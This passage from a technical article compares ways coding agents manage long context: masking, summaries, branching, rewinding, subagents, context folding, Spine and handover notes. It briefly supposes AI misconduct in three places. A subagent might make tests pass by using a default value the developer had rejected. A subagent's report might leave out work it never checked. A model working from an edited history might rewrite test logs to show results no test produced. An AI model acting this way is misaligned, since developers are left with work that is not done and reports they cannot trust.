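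In 96 of those cases, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the carry-over disappeared every time. They take this as evidence that content matters more than length. But removing the earlier replies left nothing to carry over, so the test could hardly have come out differently.

Removing every reply is riskier in a coding agent than in a chat, where replies are mostly answers, because an agent's replies also record what it tried and why. Claude Code's reasoning-clearing bug destroyed this kind of record. Huang and colleagues also trained a filter to decide for each message whether the old replies would help. It preserved over 99% of the full history's performance but still used 87% of the tokens.

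### Choosing between deletion and a summary

Deleting old material works better than rewriting it when the agent can get the material back. It can reread source files, search again and rerun repeatable tests, and what it gets will be more current than what was deleted. Nearly all the results that favour deletion come from tasks of this kind, with a single goal stated in the first message.

A summary is better than masking for output the agent can't reproduce, such as an error from a service that has since recovered, and for conclusions it pieced together from dozens of logs. Masking can preserve these too if the agent states them in its own text before the output leaves the window.

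An agent can lose its plan even when the remaining text is left unaltered. In the mouse-copy experiment, pi-vcc did no better than Pi's summaries, while TC, which deleted less of the conversation itself, did much better.

In very long sessions, a harness can mask old outputs first and summarise only when the masked history gets too long. Lindenbauer and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-Coder 480B on 50 tasks. They masked all but the ten newest outputs, delayed each summary until 43 steps were ready to summarise instead of 21, and gave the summariser the unmasked text. The combination cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. When they kept the original 21 steps, the cost of more frequent summaries cancelled the saving.

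## Branching, rewinding and delegating

Masking and summaries shorten a history after unwanted text has entered it. A developer can also keep a side investigation out of the main history by running it in a copy of the conversation or giving it to a second agent. If the investigation is already in the main history, the developer can rewind to a point before it. The hard part is usually getting the useful result back into the main session.

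### A side question in its own branch

A branch is a copy of a conversation up to a chosen point, continued separately from the original. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes ContextBranch, a small Python library that handles conversations much as the version-control program Git handles code.

In their example, a developer has a Python program that takes 45 minutes to process a daily 10-gigabyte batch and has to finish within an hour. After 12 turns about speeding up the Python, the developer wonders whether to rewrite the slowest parts in Rust, a faster language. Asking in the same conversation would put the Rust discussion in front of the model at every later Python question, while a new conversation would lose the 12 turns. ContextBranch offers four operations for this situation:

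1. **Checkpoint.** The developer saves the conversation after turn 12, when it has 24 messages. Nothing that happens later can change the saved copy.
2. **Branch.** ContextBranch copies the 24 messages into a new branch. The developer asks about Rust there, and three turns add messages 25 to 30.
3. **Switch.** The developer makes a second branch from the same checkpoint and moves to it. The model now receives the original 24 messages and nothing about Rust. Three turns about Dask, a Python library for parallel processing, add messages 31 to 36.
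4. **Inject.** The developer decides against Rust, but message 28 explained memory-mapped files, which would help the Python version too. ContextBranch copies that one message into the Python branch.

The Python branch has 31 messages instead of 36. ContextBranch puts message 28 directly after the checkpoint, ahead of the Dask discussion, so a provider with a prompt cache would have to reprocess the six Dask messages. It also leaves out the question that message 28 answered. The algorithm includes a check that an injected reply doesn't contradict the conversation it joins, but doesn't specify how to detect a contradiction. A developer can avoid these problems by typing the idea as a new message at the end.

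### Thirty conversations with deliberate distractions

Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari tested branching on 30 scenarios, three for each of ten kinds of software problem. Each scenario began with five or six turns about one problem, such as a dashboard that loads slowly because it sends too many database queries. Three digressions of three turns each followed, on topics such as switching to a different web framework. A final message returned to the original problem and added a new constraint.

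A January 2024 version of GPT-4 answered both with the full history, which averaged 31 messages, and with branching. With branching, it received only the opening discussion and the final message, 13 messages in all. In a separate session, GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 without being told which history had produced it.

| Criterion | Full history | Branched |
|---|---:|---:|
| Relevance | 8.93 | 9.00 |
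| Accuracy | 9.03 | 9.07 |
| Focus | 8.70 | 9.10 |
| Use of earlier context | 7.37 | 7.87 |
| Specificity | 8.27 | 8.33 |
| **Average** | **8.46** | **8.67** |

The average rose by 0.21 points (2.5%), equivalent to about one extra point on one of the five criteria per conversation. Twenty scenarios improved, nine did not change and one got slightly worse. The largest gain was a full point (13.2%), in two scenarios. In one of these, the developer wanted a modest first step towards tidying a 600-line file, and the answer based on the full history also discussed database migration and live notifications.

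This is weak evidence that branching leads to better code. Accuracy barely changed, and nobody ran any code. Answers score higher on focus when they ignore the digressions, which the branched version never contained. The digressions were deliberately irrelevant, but a real side investigation usually bears on the main problem, so removing it can lose useful information. The test never used the inject operation, so it doesn't show how well a developer can recover that information.

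The reported effect size, 0.73 standard deviations, also looks too high, because the paper's t-statistic of 2.73 over 30 pairs gives 2.73/√30, or about 0.50. The benefit could be larger in long sessions, though, because 18 extra messages are a mild distraction compared with the tens of thousands of tokens a coding agent can add in one investigation.

### Branches that edit the same project

The main coding agents have branching. Codex's `/fork` copies the conversation into a new thread, and the user can resume either one later (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Slash Commands Complete Reference*). Claude Code's `/branch` also keeps the original session. For quick questions, Codex has `/side`, which opens a temporary fork and returns to the main thread when the user presses Esc. Hidden instructions in these side conversations present the inherited history as reference material and discourage the model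 from changing files unless the user asks (OpenAI, 2026).

Branching a conversation copies its history but not the project's files. If one branch edits a file, the file also changes for the other branches, but their histories contain no record of the edit. Each branch that edits code needs its own copy of the files, such as a Git worktree, which is a second working folder for the same project.

Separate copies can still contradict each other. Suppose one branch makes `tenant` a required argument of `get_user`, while another adds a report that calls `get_user(id)`. The branches changed different files, so Git merges them without a conflict, and the new report fails the first time it runs. Running the full test suite after the merge will catch this if a test covers the report. The developer should then continue in one branch's conversation and describe the other branch's changes there, because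 neither conversation's history matches the combined code.

### Rewinding and the files on disk

Rewinding drops every message after a chosen point. The agent has usually changed files since then, so the developer also has to decide whether to keep those changes. Claude Code saves the state of the files before each user message, and its `/rewind` menu can restore the conversation, the code or both.

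Suppose the agent gave `tenant` a default value and the developer wants to undo that.

| What the developer restores | What the model knows | What is on disk | What the developer should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and code | Nothing about the default | No default | Why a default is wrong, or the agent may try it again |
| Conversation only | Nothing about the default | The default | That the default is still there and has to go |
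| Code only | That it added a default | No default | That the edit is gone |

One user describes the last case in the forum post *Codex VS Code Plugin*. After the user reverted the agent's changes with Git, the chat often continued as if those changes were still in place, and the user had to explain what had changed and ask it to look at the code again.

Restoring the code doesn't always restore all of it. Anthropic lists several kinds of change that Claude Code's rewind misses:

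- changes made by shell commands, such as deleting or moving a file
- edits by most subagents
- most edits that the developer or another session made
- edits to files that are symbolic or hard links

Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints, and by default deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one.

GitHub's Copilot CLI also lets the user rewind the conversation alone or together with the files. According to GitHub, rewinding skips files over 10 megabytes and files the developer has edited since Copilot's last change, and it can't restore a turn that changed more than 500 files. But GitHub also warns on the same help page that rewinding reverts the whole workspace, including manual edits, and deletes any newer files. The warning looks like a leftover from an earlier version, but committing the work to Git first is an easy precaution.

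Cline takes snapshots more often, saving the project files every time it changes one or runs a command, according to Cline's *Checkpoints*. These snapshots should also cover most damage done by shell commands.

Codex once had an `/undo` command that, according to an older OpenAI guide, also reverted file changes. In the forum thread */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, one user asks for it back and another replies that branching already serves the same purpose. They disagree about whether Codex can branch from older messages, but both accept that branching leaves code changes in place.

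### Rewriting the history in plain language

Going back ten messages to remove one mistake also removes anything useful in the other nine. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) proposes letting the user correct the conversation history instead. In the prototype, built on Gemini 2.5, a user asks about Ireland's GDP in 2021 and realises a few answers later that the question should have been about Iceland in 2022. The user switches to an edit mode and types the correction. The model then rewrites the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, and the new version replaces the old one.

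Seventeen people, nearly all researchers or software professionals, did three tasks of this kind with both an editable chat and an ordinary one. They rated the editable version higher on all five questions, including how easy corrections were to make, and were less inclined to start a new chat when using it. In one sample conversation per task, the edited history averaged 238 tokens, compared with 581 for the ordinary chat.

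Barry and Hines did not measure whether later answers improved. One of the five questions was whether the conversation was free of outdated information, which rewriting is designed to remove. Some participants objected that useful original text had disappeared and wanted a version history or a view of what had changed.

The method would suit a coding agent less well. Rewriting a 100,000-token history would cost $2.50 in output tokens at Opus 5's price. More seriously, much of a coding history records things that happened, so if the developer edited it to assume that `tenant` had always been required, the model might rewrite old test logs to show results that no test had produced. Limiting the edit to the user's messages and the model's plans would avoid that.

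### Handing work to a subagent

A subagent is a second agent that starts with its own empty context, does part of the work and returns only a report. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens, and its report is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes using them in Codex to keep test logs, stack traces and exploration notes out of the conversation where the developer sets requirements and makes decisions.

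A subagent can also be cheaper. Suppose the main history has 100,000 tokens, and finding out whether any script calls `get_user` indirectly takes 15 model calls. At Opus 5's prices, re-reading the main history for those calls costs $0.75. If a subagent starts with 15,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and brief, storing and re-reading them costs about $0.20. Writing the brief and the report adds about $0.05. The saving disappears if the report is not good enough and the main agent repeats the search.

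When delegation goes wrong, the cause is usually the brief given to the subagent or the report it returns. The subagent has not seen the conversation, so it does not know what the developer ruled out. If the main agent asks it to "update the remaining callers of `get_user` and make the tests pass", it could satisfy the request by giving `tenant` a default value, which the developer has already rejected. The brief needs to include the rejected approach, the reason for rejecting it, and any files that are off limits.

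A subagent's report can also leave out too much. For example, it might say "All seven callers now pass `tenant`" without mentioning a nightly script that builds its call from text, which the subagent had no way to check. The main agent sees only the report, so it would go on as if the work were complete. *Common Strategies for Context Management* describes a remedy from Anthropic's research system, in which subagents save their output outside the conversation and return a reference to it. The main agent can then open the full findings when the summary isn't enough. Asking every subagent to list what it did not check also helps.

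### Folding a finished subtask

One way around the brief is to let the same agent do the side work with the main history still in view, then remove the details. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, built this into an agent with two extra tools:

1. The agent plans in the main thread. When it reaches a subtask that will produce a lot of text, it calls the branch tool with detailed instructions to itself.
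2. It carries out the subtask, with the main history followed by the new work in its context.
3. It calls the return tool with a message describing the outcome.
4. The harness removes everything between the two calls, and the main thread continues with only the message added. The text before the branch is unchanged, so its cache remains valid.

Sun and colleagues used Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, to test the method on the 500 bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified. They also trained a version of the model for each method with reinforcement learning.

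| Method | Context limit in tokens | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | 32,768 | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| Full history | 327,680 | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Summary whenever the context is full | 32,768 | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Context Folding | 32,768 | 49.2% | 58.0% |

After training, the folding agent did as well as an agent that kept its full history and had ten times the context limit. Its 0.6-point lead amounts to three tasks, and even its three-point lead over summaries could be chance. The folding agent also made more tool calls, averaging 96.5 per task against 55.4 for the trained agent with the long history.

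The model did not fold well at first. It did bulky work in the main thread, or finished a subtask without returning and began the next one inside the same branch. Training on the test results alone raised the score to 56.4%, but the share of runs that finished within the limit fell from 78.1% to 61.2%. Sun and colleagues therefore added penalties for a main thread that grew past half the limit, for failed tool calls and for branches that strayed beyond their instructions. The share of runs that finished rose to 96.2%, and branches kept to their instructions 75.4% of the time, up from 47.3%.

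*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the difficulty of such training to the summaries, because each one changes what the model sees afterwards. Its method trains 5.19 times as fast, but it is designed for search agents.

### Nested subtasks in Spine

Subtasks often contain smaller ones. An agent that is updating a parser may stop to fix a compilation error, then go back to the parser. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spine*, let the agent mark these levels itself, with no extra training. It has four commands:

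- `Open` starts a subtask inside the current one.
- `Close` ends it and submits a result.
- `Next` closes one subtask and opens another at the same level.
- `Spawn` sends independent subtasks to other agents, which work in parallel.

Spine stores the session as a tree and builds each request from it. Unfinished subtasks appear in full, while finished ones appear only as results, such as "targeted crates compile". Their details stay in the tree. In a recorded run, closing a parser update reduced the next request from 65,815 tokens to 19,207 and kept the remaining work in context.

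Xiang and colleagues added Spine to Codex and ran it with GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Milestone, where an agent takes seven projects through 98 dependent stages. The score combines how much new behaviour works with how much old behaviour still works.

| Method | Score | Stages completed | Average input per request | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex's own compaction | 38.1% | 14 | 131,200 tokens | $681 |
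| Context Folding, without its training | 37.1% | 13 | 87,300 tokens | $596 |
| A subagent for every subtask | 42.4% | 17 | 65,300 tokens | $1,750 |
| Spine | 42.6% | 19 | 72,300 tokens | $461 |

The subagent system scored about the same as Spine but cost 3.8 times as much. It made 32,650 model requests, most of them from subagents, compared with 8,792 for Spine. In one stage, its main agent issued twelve commands just to wait for other agents and tried fourteen times to create a subagent, failing three times because too many were already running. This baseline delegated every subtask, even when the next step depended on the result, so it shows the cost of overusing subagents. A developer who delegates one large search would pay far less.

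The main comparison had only one run per project, too few to tell whether the difference between 19 and 17 completed stages was due to chance. A smaller test with three runs per setting gives better evidence for the design. On three of the projects, allowing only one level of subtasks lowered the score by 5.6 to 7.8 points. Hiding the markers that show which subtasks are open made the average request 64% to 97% longer, probably because the agent lost track of open subtasks and closed them late.

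Spine also raised scores in Pi with two other models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it raised the average share of ProgramBench tests passed from 62.6% to 73.4%, at 5.4% higher cost. If a result omits something, the parent task doesn't receive it, as with a subagent's report.

### Notes and plans for a fresh session

Notes saved to disk let a new session continue the work after the old history is gone. Anthropic describes agents that keep a file such as `NOTES.md`, update it as they work and read it again after a reset. Its main example is Claude playing Pokémon, where the agent kept maps and running tallies across thousands of steps and used them to keep playing for hours. Anthropic gives no measurement of how much such notes help with coding.

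According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude Code now saves relevant memories automatically, whereas users once had to add them to the `CLAUDE.md` file. The article also recommends giving the agent references as code, such as a detailed test suite that serves as the specification. A test suite is useful for handing work to a new session because that session can run the tests instead of relying on a description.

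The decisions behind the code still need words. For the `get_user` change, a handover file can hold the same points as Pi's summary of that session, plus two that the summary lacked:

```
In progress: billing.py is edited, but one billing test fails
Not verified: whether any script builds its call to get_user from text
```

The line of unverified points keeps the agent from mistaking a guess for a fact in the next session, as happened in several summaries in the mouse-copy experiment. The line about `billing.py` becomes wrong as soon as the test passes. Claude Code and Codex usually followed outdated instruction files even when the code contradicted them, so the agent should update this file with each commit, and the developer should delete it when the work is finished.

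A developer can test the file while the old session is still open. They start a new session, have it read the file and, before it edits anything, ask what it would do first. If the answer is wrong, the old session probably still holds the missing detail.
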